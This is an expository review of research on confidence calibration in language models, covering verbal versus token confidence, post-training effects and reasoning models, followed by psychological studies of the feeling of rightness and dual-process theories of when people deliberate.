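If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, its stated confidence might be better calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five assistant models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and compared verbal confidence with sampling agreement. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.024 and sampling agreement 0.078. Asking for several guesses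 with a probability for each often helped. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. They tested five models on eight datasets and found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, although its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

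Xiong and colleagues concluded that sampling agreement works better than verbal confidence, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. Their averages for GPT-3.5 over five datasets show that much of the disagreement comes from the prompt and the measure:

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated after step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated with several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
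| Agreement among five attempts | 0.187 | 0.730 |

With a prompt that asked for several guesses, verbal confidence was about as well calibrated as sampling agreement but ranked answers less well. Tian and colleagues found a similar difference on trivia using another measure of ranking, based on how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. Sampling agreement scored slightly higher than single-guess verbal confidence for GPT-4 (0.950 against 0.937) and clearly higher for Claude 1 (0.915 against 0.839). On TruthfulQA, however, verbal confidence ranked answers better for most of the models, perhaps because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in every sample.

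### Which kind of post-training does the damage

Later studies compared different kinds of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's possible answers by meaning and compares the probability of each group with how often it is right. By this measure, base models were well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. The study also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), and one after supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of responses that people preferred over ones they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

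The proposed explanation is that base training and supervised fine-tuning use proper scoring rules, but DPO does not. If people prefer one answer to another, DPO pushes the two answers' probabilities apart, regardless of how likely the preferred answer is to be correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found worse calibration after DPO than after any other method it compared.

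Calibration errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and 21.2% for GPT-4o. Adjusting GPT-4o's confidence using a small pre-trained model, without labelled answers, reduced its ECE to 7.0%. Like the 2022 temperature correction, this result suggests that much of the miscalibration is in the scale of the probabilities.

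The chat format may add to the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which assistant models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### Why token and verbal confidence rank answers differently

Suppose someone asks an assistant model for the capital of Australia and for the painter of an obscure portrait. On the first question, the model gives a probability of 0.80 to the full sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and 0.15 to the bare word "Canberra". The right answer has a total probability of 0.95, but token confidence in "Canberra" is only 0.15. On the second question, the model gives 0.30 to one painter's name and spreads the rest over other names. Token confidence is therefore higher for the painter than for Canberra, although the model is much less certain of the painter.

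If the prompt also asks for only a short guess, the probability of the full-sentence answer shifts to the one-word answer. Token confidence in "Canberra" might rise to 0.95, while confidence in the painter rises only to 0.35. The two answers are now ranked correctly, though the model itself has not changed. If asked to state its confidence, the model may well give 95% for both answers, and frequent ties like this pull AUROC towards 0.5.

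Kadavath and colleagues had already given a reason to use lettered options, which is that probability can be split among different wordings of the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much the surrounding text affects token confidence. They tested five open assistant models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four datasets. Each model first gave a short guess and a probability that it was right. They then kept the answer, its stated probability and its mark for correctness fixed, and measured its token confidence after three different texts.

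| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the question and "Answer:" | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbal confidence had a higher AUROC than token confidence in two of these comparisons and a lower one in the third, although the answers were the same in all three. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. A change of scale cannot explain the switch, because it would not affect AUROC.

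The average ECE of token confidence was similar with both texts, but the confidence itself changed greatly. It averaged 0.149 after the question and "Answer:", where it was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was too high in all 20 combinations. Which text gives better calibration therefore depends on the model's accuracy. The original prompt never gave the better ECE for models that were right less than half the time.

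Kim and Kang then changed the prompt in stages. Moving "Answer:" into the model's reply made little difference. An instruction to give only a short guess reduced the AUROC advantage of verbal confidence from 0.153 to −0.019, and the full request for a guess and a probability reduced it to −0.055. This fits the Canberra example, though Kim and Kang don't attribute the effect to any single part of the prompt. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, which have no alternative wordings, and there the prompt never changed which signal had the higher AUROC.

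The text used to measure token confidence should depend on how the score will be used. A system that uses token confidence to decide whether to show a model's answer should measure the answer's probability after the prompt that produced it. A threshold set under one prompt does not carry over to another, because changing the prompt can move the same answer's probability from 0.15 to 0.73. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

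### Stated confidence near the ceiling

Verbal confidence can also fail by hardly varying, as Gemma 4 31B's did on one test. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions before trying to train it to state its confidence more accurately. The model got 57.2% right but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

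Other signals from the same model separated right answers from wrong ones much better. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and position. So the low score for stated confidence does not mean the model lacked information about which answers were right. Cacioli's figure of 0.999 for ten repeated attempts is not a fair comparison, because it is based on the number of correct attempts, which requires the answer key.

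Stated confidence that barely changes can look reliable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o, using three checks that need no answer key. The first tests whether confidence in an equivalent answer stays the same when the instructions are reworded. The second compares answers that have the same meaning but different wording, which should receive the same confidence. The third compares answers with different meanings, which should usually receive different confidence.

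On SciQ, a set of science questions, verbal confidence scored 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1 on the first two checks but 0.03 on the third. This means confidence differed only about 0.03 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On the same check, P(True) scored 0.18 and the probability of the answer's wording scored 0.17. Verbal confidence also scored only 0.07 on the third check on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. Its ECE was 0.61 on PopQA, compared with 0.15 on SciQ, as one would expect if stated confidence stays high while accuracy falls.

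The third check has a weakness, because two answers with different meanings can both be wrong, and similar confidence in them is then reasonable. Kim and Kang avoided this by giving each model a reference answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, taking the wrong answer from another model's mistakes. On average, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the reference answer. It was the same for both answers in 46% of pairs and higher for the wrong one in 22%. Average stated confidence fell to 0.183 for an answer that belonged to a different question, so the models could state low confidence when an answer was obviously out of place.

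The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than its correctness did. On trivia questions, the models assigned 0.114 more confidence to one accepted form of an answer than to another. They also used the favoured form more often themselves.

Token confidence can be robust to small changes in wording, such as "answer the question" versus "provide an answer to the question", while depending heavily on whether the prompt asks for a short answer at all. This could explain why *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports high robustness while Kim and Kang found large shifts. All ten reworded prompts in *Calibration Is Not Enough* told the model to give only a concise answer, and the presence of such an instruction made most of the difference in Kim and Kang's experiment.

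### Does writing out reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four underlying models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model had to reason step by step, assess its confidence and choose one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

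Higher accuracy does not fully explain the improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%), but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). The gains varied in size. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower ECE than its counterpart (0.042 against 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769). Much of its advantage came from using more of the confidence scale, since its counterpart chose one of the top two ranges more than 80% of the time.

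In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. These models' stated confidence tended to be 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when they had to pick the closest one. Yoon and colleagues consider this an unearned advantage of the format. However, a result that matches none of the options is real evidence of a mistake, as it would be for a person.

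To see when calibration improved, the researchers cut the reasoning off at each tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while the other models' generally did not. This may explain why step-by-step prompts did not improve the calibration of verbal confidence for Tian and colleagues, who tested older models without reasoning training.

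Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model state its confidence again. These are its results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning the model could read | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of course | 0.161 | 0.734 |
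| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and changes of course from the text worsened ECE the most, while removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence had little effect. This suggests that the stated confidence depends partly on whether the text contains a serious alternative to the chosen answer. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved how it ranked its answers. Because the researchers changed the text, these results are stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between models. But another model, GPT-4.1, rewrote the text for the last two kinds of edit, so some of the effect could come from unfamiliar text.

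Non-reasoning models improved too when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning models rarely stated confidence below 55%, even on NonambigQA, where they got about half the questions wrong.

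*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that reasoning can instead break the calibration of base models when researchers measure confidence by the probability of each meaning. The proposed reason is that this calibration depends on the model having information about how likely each answer is before it starts writing, which it may lack when the answer emerges only from the reasoning. This result is compatible with that of Yoon and colleagues, who asked for confidence after the reasoning.

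### Frontier models in 2026

Cacioli asked 20 models, including several leading ones from early 2026, to keep or withdraw their answers to a 524-item monitoring battery. The items cover six areas, ranging from learning rules about invented objects to comparing numbers. The main measure is the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. It uses the models' choices instead of stated confidence percentages, and the prompt attaches no reward or penalty to withdrawing.

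Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, at 39.4 percentage points, followed by GPT-5.4 at 27.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was −1.0, because it kept nearly everything. Reasoning did not guarantee a better result. The version of Qwen 80B that reasons before answering had a difference of 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the version that does not. The gains in stated confidence that Yoon and colleagues found therefore may not extend to a model's choice to stand by an answer.

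Accuracy and this difference were close to unrelated across the 20 models, with a correlation of 0.16, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted. GLM-5, the most accurate model apart from DeepSeek R1, came ninth on the difference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came 13th on accuracy but second on the difference. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across tasks.

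Results for single areas are much less certain than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference was 93.0 points on the number tasks and 8.3 on the learning tasks, but it got 97.7% of the 88 number items right, leaving only two wrong answers. It must have withdrawn both, along with about six right ones. If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, the difference would have fallen to about 43 points. Cacioli gave each item to each model only once, so we can't tell how often that would happen.

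The battery also showed no consistent effect of model size. On the items designed to test calibration, the difference rose from 17.1 to 27.7 points between the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models, fell from 30.1 to 11.2 across three Qwen models, and barely changed for Gemma. On six deliberately misleading items about invented objects, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept all their answers and chose to bet that they were right.

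In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli takes this as a sign that it monitors its answers but does not adjust its approach in advance. A simpler possible explanation is that a hint can earn at most half credit, so answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit this way, so it may have had little reason to choose anything else.

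## Experiments on the feeling of rightness in people

People answer many questions with the first thing that comes to mind and reconsider only some of those answers. In *Instinct vs Reason* (2010), Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, described an intuition as having two aspects, the answer and a judgement of how right it feels. She proposed that people are more likely to reconsider an answer when this feeling of rightness is weak.

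The proposal addressed a gap in dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones. According to these theories, many reasoning errors occur because people accept a fast answer that slower thought could have corrected, but it was unclear what makes people start thinking slowly. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feeling of rightness is a form of monitoring and the decision to think again is a form of control. Ackerman and Thompson point out in their 2017 review, *Meta-Reasoning*, that the idea doesn't require two kinds of thinking. Any theory in which people sometimes replace their first answer has to explain when they do so.

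### The two-response procedure

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) tested the proposal by having people answer each problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. They then had unlimited time to reconsider the problem before giving a final answer. The researchers recorded the time taken to give the first answer, the rating, the time spent rethinking and whether the answer changed.

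The procedure works only if the first answer is quick. Researchers usually ask participants to confirm that they gave the first answer they thought of. Many also set a deadline, or give participants something else to keep in mind so that they can't easily deliberate. Ackerman and Thompson report good evidence that giving a first answer doesn't change the nature of the final one.

*Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) describes several of the 2011 results. One experiment used base-rate problems, which give the make-up of a group and a description of one member. For example, a group might have 95 nurses and 5 engineers, with a description that fits the stereotype of an engineer, so that the numbers favour "nurse" but the description favours "engineer". On conflicting problems like this, people gave their first answers more slowly and rated them as feeling less right than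 on problems where the numbers and the description agreed. They also spent longer rethinking and changed more answers. When the researchers divided each person's first answers into a faster and a slower half, the faster half had higher ratings.

Another of the experiments used syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. As a shortcut, people often favour conclusions that start with the less informative of the premises' quantifiers, such as "some" rather than "all". When a conclusion fitted the shortcut, people answered faster, felt more certain and reconsidered less. In a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) note that such a shortcut can produce confident answers whether or not the conclusion is valid.

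In each of Wang and Thompson's first two experiments, 64 people judged 32 syllogisms, rated their answers from 0 to 100 and said whether they would like to try each problem again.

| Average rating of answers | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Given faster than the person's median time | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| Given slower than the person's median time | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| The person did not want to try again | 83.6 | 84.6 |
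| The person wanted to try again | 75.5 | 74.5 |

The difference in ratings between fast and slow answers was consistent across people but was only 2 or 3 points. The difference between answers people wanted to keep and those they wanted to retry was 8 to 10 points, which suggests that the ratings reflected more than speed.

Researchers have found similar patterns outside logic problems. Walker's *Intuitive Confidence Reflects Speed of Initial Responses in Point Spread Predictions* linked confidence to response speed in people's forecasts of basketball games. In *Metacognition in moral decisions*, Vega, Mata and colleagues (2020) used the two-response procedure with moral dilemmas and found that the feeling of rightness helped predict what people did when they could reconsider. Since moral dilemmas often have no agreed right answer, the feeling can guide further thought even where nobody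 can measure its accuracy.

### Thinking longer without doing better

In 2014, Thompson and Johnson used the procedure to study whether the extra thought helps. Their 103 participants solved base-rate problems, syllogisms, causal reasoning problems and problems on "denominator neglect", the error of looking at the number of winning chances and ignoring the total, as when someone prefers 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10. Each task had one version in which a tempting answer conflicted with the correct one and another in which the two agreed. Participants also took an intelligence test.

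Both high and low scorers on the intelligence test gave lower feeling-of-rightness ratings on the conflict problems, so the conflict affected their feelings even in their first, quick answers. High scorers showed a larger difference between conflict and non-conflict problems in how long they rethought and how often they changed their answers. This extra rethinking gave them an advantage in reaching the correct answer only on the base-rate problems. They were already more accurate in their first answers.

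A weak feeling of rightness can therefore lead people to think longer about the problems that need it without making them more accurate. In terms of the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, people may choose well which answers to check but still have a low repair rate. People also often keep their first answer after reconsidering, so when the final answer is right, it was usually right from the start. Ackerman and Thompson describe this as one of the most surprising findings from this procedure. It is a problem for theories in which deliberation mainly corrects mistaken intuitions, and De Neys has proposed a different account of when people switch to deliberation.

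### The bat and the ball

A well-known question asks for the price of a ball if buying it with a bat comes to 110 cents and the bat is 100 cents dearer. The ball costs 5 cents, because if its price is x, the bat costs x + 100, so 2x + 100 = 110. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents and together they would cost 120.

The question is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013), in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, gave the test to 86 students in Indiana and asked how well they and others had done. In a second study, 75 students in Lisbon rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 9. The table compares people who gave the tempting answer to all three questions with people who answered all three correctly.

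| Judgement | All three wrong | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Own number of right answers (Indiana) | 2.31 | 2.93 |
| Share of other people who solved all three (Indiana) | 74.5% | 37.7% |
| Average confidence from 1 to 9 (Lisbon) | 7.30 | 8.70 |

People who got all three problems wrong thought they had solved more than two of them, and about two thirds said they would bet money on their answers. They also thought most other people had solved all three, when only 19% had.

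People were badly overconfident in their wrong answers, but they were still more confident in their right ones, so their confidence partly distinguished the two. Average confidence in the two Lisbon groups differed by 0.76 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The Lisbon students who gave a mixture of right and tempting answers were also more confident in their right answers, rating them 8.30 against 7.07 for the tempting ones.

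People gave these ratings after answering without a time limit, so the ratings measure confidence in a final answer, not the feeling of rightness about a first one. People who answered "5 cents" may have started with "10 cents" and felt sure of it too. Mata and colleagues suggest that correct solvers are more confident because they know about the tempting answer and why it is wrong. Most correct solvers guessed that other people had given the tempting answer, which supports this explanation.

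Evidence from people who thought aloud makes this explanation less certain. *Tell Us What You Really Think* reports that people who correctly answered a verbal version of the test had very rarely considered the tempting wrong answer. Mata and colleagues waited until participants had finished before asking about other people's answers, and the question could have led some participants to notice the trap. The two tests also use different problems, and people who answer correctly may consider the tempting answer more often when a problem involves arithmetic.

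### How well the feeling tracks correctness

The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people infer their confidence from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, rather than reading it directly from memory. On his account, confidence is accurate only to the extent that those cues correlate with being right. In one experiment by Koriat and colleagues, people studied material and predicted how much they would recall. Their predictions were similar for a test immediately afterwards and one a week later, apparently because the material felt equally well learned.

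In their chapter, Ackerman and Thompson report that the correlation between confidence and accuracy in reasoning is modest on simple tasks and can be zero on hard ones. Wang and Thompson used some syllogisms so hard that accuracy was no better than chance, yet ratings averaged about 83 out of 100.

Some cues make people's confidence more accurate. For example, people are less sure about problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, and these problems are harder than ones that suggest only one answer. Other cues mislead people. They feel more confident when they reason about familiar subjects, although familiarity can make their reasoning worse by bringing in background beliefs. They also judge the scrambled word HIWEN to be easier to solve than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, when it is actually harder.

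Koriat found that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions is more closely related to how many others choose the same answer than to whether it is right. On questions that most people get wrong, those who choose the popular wrong answer therefore tend to be more confident than those who choose the right one. But when people in Lisbon took the Cognitive Reflection Test, the minority who answered correctly were more confident. One possible reason is that anyone who thinks of "5 cents", the correct answer to the test's bat-and-ball problem, can confirm it by adding the prices, while someone recalling a fact often has nothing to check it against.

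The greater confidence of correct solvers may also depend on the task. In a third study, Mata and colleagues gave 46 people base-rate problems. The seven who consistently or almost consistently relied on the base rates were not reliably more confident than the 26 who relied on the stereotypes. But with only seven people in one group, the study could have missed a real difference.

People's general trust in their intuition seems to be no better a guide to accuracy than their feeling about a particular answer. In *Can People Judge the Veracity of Their Intuitions?*, Leach and Weick combined data from 400 people on a task where they had to pick up a hidden rule from examples. Those who trusted their intuitions more did not perform better.

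Training can correct people's overconfidence without improving their discrimination, as recalibration does for a model. Ackerman and Thompson cite a study in which university students received training in solving difficult syllogisms. The students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### The dispute over fluency

Thompson and colleagues attribute much of the feeling of rightness to fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (2013) reports that, on two kinds of problem, people rated their first answers higher on feeling of rightness when they gave them faster. These ratings predicted how long people rethought and whether they changed their answers. But response time is an indirect measure of fluency and also includes the time needed to make the physical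 response, so people might feel surer simply because they responded quickly.

Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested this possibility in two experiments that varied how long the physical response took. This had no detectable effect on ratings of rightness or on how much people reflected. Stewart's earlier thesis on the same question, *Speed of Response does not Affect Feelings of Rightness in Reasoning*, concludes that the result is consistent with the fluency account, although the title might suggest otherwise. The result removes a rival explanation, but it does not show that coming up with an answer faster makes people surer of it.

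Another experiment, described in Ackerman and Thompson's review, did change fluency directly. People saw a problem followed by a proposed solution and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solutions appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300. This is good evidence that timing affects how right an answer seems, though people were judging solutions they had been shown, not their own.

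In experiments in Saskatchewan, Wang and Thompson tested whether the feeling of rightness itself makes people reconsider. After answering each syllogism, participants saw a randomly chosen number (10, 20, 80 or 90) and said whether their chance of solving the problem correctly, if they saw it again, was higher or lower than that percentage. Such numbers, called anchors, tend to pull later estimates towards them. Because participants had already answered, the anchor could change their rating but not the fluency of their answer.

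High anchors raised the ratings by 2.2 points in the first experiment and 2.6 in the second (partial η², a measure of the share of variation explained, was 0.11 and 0.12), but had no significant effect on which problems people wanted to retry. The anchors also had no significant effect in two further experiments, which left out the rating. In all four experiments, people were more inclined to retry the problems they had answered slowly, although the difference was only marginally significant in one. Wang and Thompson conclude that fluency drives both the rating and the wish to retry, and that changing the rating alone doesn't change behaviour.

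A change of 2 points seems large enough to affect people's choices, because the ratings of fast and slow answers differed by about the same amount, and people wanted to retry 3 to 8 percentage points more of the slow ones. However, as Wang and Thompson suggest, the anchor may have changed the number people reported without changing how right the answer felt. If so, the experiments show that a rating is an imperfect measure of the feeling, and Thompson's original proposal could still be correct.

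The evidence that fluency causes people to retry is also weaker than the conclusion implies, because slow answers may just be answers to harder problems. Wang and Thompson tried to vary fluency with two kinds of syllogism. People can judge the first kind of syllogism's conclusion by picturing a single arrangement of the people described, but the second kind requires at least two. People took 2 to 3 seconds longer on the second kind and rated their answers about 4 points lower, but they were clearly more inclined to retry these problems in only one of the four experiments.

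Wang and Thompson reply that the two kinds of problem overlapped too much in how quickly people answered them. About 56% of answers to the easier kind were fast, compared with 45% for the harder kind. If people want to retry slow answers at most 8 percentage points more often than fast ones, this 11-point difference would change the overall retry rate by less than one point, which the experiments were too small to detect. This explains the missing effect, but the evidence linking fluency to retrying is still mostly correlational.

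Hard-to-read fonts did not lower people's feeling of rightness, but in three of the four experiments that measured response time, people took longer over the problems. *On Spoken Confidence* (Stewart, 2025) reports that, across four experiments, changes to how people processed a problem affected their confidence and their deliberation together, as one would expect if confidence controls deliberation. But some changes affected how much people deliberated without a matching change in confidence. Confidence is therefore probably one of several causes of further thought.

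### What makes people stop thinking

A strong feeling of rightness can keep people from reconsidering an answer at all. On problems that take longer, they need another way to decide when to stop. According to Ackerman and Thompson's chapter, people stop either because their current answer seems good enough or because they see no reasonable chance of finding a better one.

To study when people stop thinking and answer, researchers ask them to rate their confidence every few seconds while they work on a problem, and once more when they answer. Confidence usually rises over time, but late answers have lower confidence than early ones. Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model explains this by proposing that people lower the confidence they require as time passes. Someone might require 80% in the first few seconds but accept 50% after a minute. If the required level stayed fixed, early and late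 answers would have about the same confidence. In some experiments, people gave answers with confidence as low as 20%, even though they could have said "I don't know".

The same wrong answer can have different causes. Ackerman and Thompson list three reasons someone who could solve the bat-and-ball problem might still answer "10 cents". The answer may feel right, it may feel doubtful but good enough for that person, or the person may not care enough about being correct to spend more time on it. Better monitoring would help in the first case. In the other two, the person already has some doubt or little reason to act on it, so a more accurate feeling might not change the answer.

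People can also think for too long. They often collect more information than they need before deciding, even when it is useless and they have to pay for it. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that people may continue until they reach a desired level of confidence, and that extra information can raise confidence whether or not it is useful.

Psychologists know much less about why people give up, because many reasoning experiments don't allow it. People may give up because they judge early on that the problem can't be solved. They sometimes judge whether a problem is solvable quickly and accurately, but they can also spend a long time on problems that have no solution.

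### How asking for a rating may affect the results

In the two-response procedure, people give the rating before they rethink their answer, so longer rethinking cannot cause a low rating. But something else, such as the difficulty of the problem, could cause both. Participants also know that they will have a second chance, which people don't always have in everyday life, and they have to rate a feeling they might otherwise not have noticed. Either could make them more likely to reconsider.

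Wang and Thompson's last two experiments were meant to address the second concern by leaving out the rating. People still preferred to retry the problems they had answered slowly, and Wang and Thompson conclude that asking for a rating did not change how people approached the task. However, participants still had to say whether their chance of solving each problem was above or below the anchor. This is itself a judgement of confidence, so neither experiment included a condition without such questions.

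Stewart's 2025 thesis more directly compared people who had to state their confidence with people who did not. It used a method adapted from research on nonhuman primates, which cannot report their confidence in words. The two groups differed substantially in how they monitored their thinking but only slightly in how they controlled it. The link between low ratings and further thought may therefore hold outside the laboratory, but the ratings are a less reliable guide to how people monitor their reasoning when nobody asks how confident they are.

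Physical measures might help researchers study doubt without relying entirely on ratings. PsyPost's *Why thinking hard feels bad* describes experiments in which problems with a tempting wrong answer increased both reported doubt and physical arousal. People who reported more doubt then spent longer on the problem, changed their answers more often and were more likely to say they had reflected on it. *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, by Cortial, Prado and Caparos, examines the role of emotion in triggering deliberation. Arousal can have many causes, so researchers would still need to show that a change in arousal reflects doubt about the answer.

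## Two-system theories of thinking compared with how language models compute

Dual-process theories, also called two-system theories, divide thinking into a fast kind, System 1, and a slow kind, System 2. They don't explain how a quick process can pick out the answers that need more thought. A weak feeling of rightness may lead people to reconsider an answer, but that doesn't explain it either. Researchers now apply the two labels to language models, which also answer some questions at once and reason at length about others, but this similarity in behaviour doesn't show that a model has two ways of computing.

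### The switch problem

In one example of denominator neglect, someone who wins by drawing a red marble prefers a large tray with 9 red marbles out of 100 to a small one with 1 out of 10. According to traditional two-system theories, fast thinking responds to the number of red marbles, and only slow thinking can take the proportions into account.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption exclusivity and argues that it leads to a paradox. People can't deliberate about everything, so something must start deliberation when the fast answer is likely to be wrong. The usual proposal is that slow thinking starts when its answer conflicts with the fast one. But that conflict can't be detected until slow thinking has already produced its answer.

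De Neys considers several ways around the paradox. One is that a low-effort form of deliberation might monitor for conflict. But if low effort is enough to find the better answer, the theory doesn't have to include high-effort deliberation, and if it isn't enough, there is no better answer to compare. Adding a third system to compare the two answers doesn't help, because it also has to wait for the slow system's answer. Running both systems all the time wastes effort and makes the fast system wait too. Theorists could instead say that people switch only when something external prompts them, which is consistent but doesn't explain how some people reach the better answer unaided.

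De Neys proposes giving up exclusivity to solve this. If fast thinking can suggest both "large tray" and "small tray", a conflict between them can start deliberation. The experiments in which people answer twice support this, since those who end with the right answer usually gave it the first time. Time pressure and memory tasks, which hinder deliberation, also lower accuracy less than exclusivity would predict. In one large study De Neys cites, they reduced average accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%.

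De Neys acknowledges that no experiment can completely rule out exclusivity, because researchers have not agreed where intuition ends and deliberation begins. Someone who answers correctly within a few seconds might have deliberated briefly. Fast and slow thinking may also reach the same answer in different ways. People who gave the right answer at once often struggled to justify it until they had time to think, and some quick "logical" judgements may rely on surface features that valid arguments tend to have.

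### A model of when people deliberate

In the model that De Neys puts forward, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which reflects how automatically the problem brings it to mind. With two competing intuitions of strength I₁ and I₂, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and continues until U falls below it. The threshold has no specified value in the model, so the examples here use 0.6.

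| Situation | I₁ | I₂ | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intuition is much stronger | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Answer |
| The two are close | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Deliberate |
| Deliberation has suppressed the second | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Stop and answer |
| Only one, weak intuition | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | Deliberate |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1 | Deliberate |

A person who deliberates can suppress an intuition, look for reasons to support it, or work out a new answer (for example, finding 220 times 30 by multiplying 22 by 3 and adding two zeros). Each of these changes the strengths of the intuitions, and therefore U. Deliberation can end by lowering U, but it can also raise U. For example, if the strengths are 0.7 and 0.45, U is 0.75. If the person then looks for a reason to support the stronger intuition and finds none, they might lower its strength to 0.5, which raises U to 0.95.

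The formula doesn't include correctness. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 in the bat-and-ball problem and "5 cents" has 0.3, the person gives the wrong answer without further thought. People deliberate on the right problems only if their wrong intuitions tend to be weak or to have competitors of similar strength.

The row with a single weak intuition shows that the model can trigger deliberation even when fast thinking hasn't produced the better answer. Switching is therefore still possible under exclusivity, but a strong wrong intuition with no competitor can't be detected because it always gives a low U.

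De Neys says the formula is probably too simple. It gives two intuitions of strength 0.1 the same uncertainty as two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between strong intuitions seems to deserve more thought. One suggested remedy is to multiply U by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But U would then be zero whenever a problem brought fewer than two intuitions to mind, so without a separate rule for such cases, the model would imply that people never deliberate about completely unfamiliar problems. The model also assumes that practice turns deliberate answers into intuitive ones, but De Neys finds little direct evidence for this so far.

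### Objections from research on metacognition

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, reply that the feeling of rightness already explains how people switch from intuition to deliberation. A weak feeling of rightness can start deliberation even if no second answer has come to mind, because the feeling also depends on fluency. They treat conflict between intuitions as a special case. They add that two-system theorists gave up exclusivity long ago.

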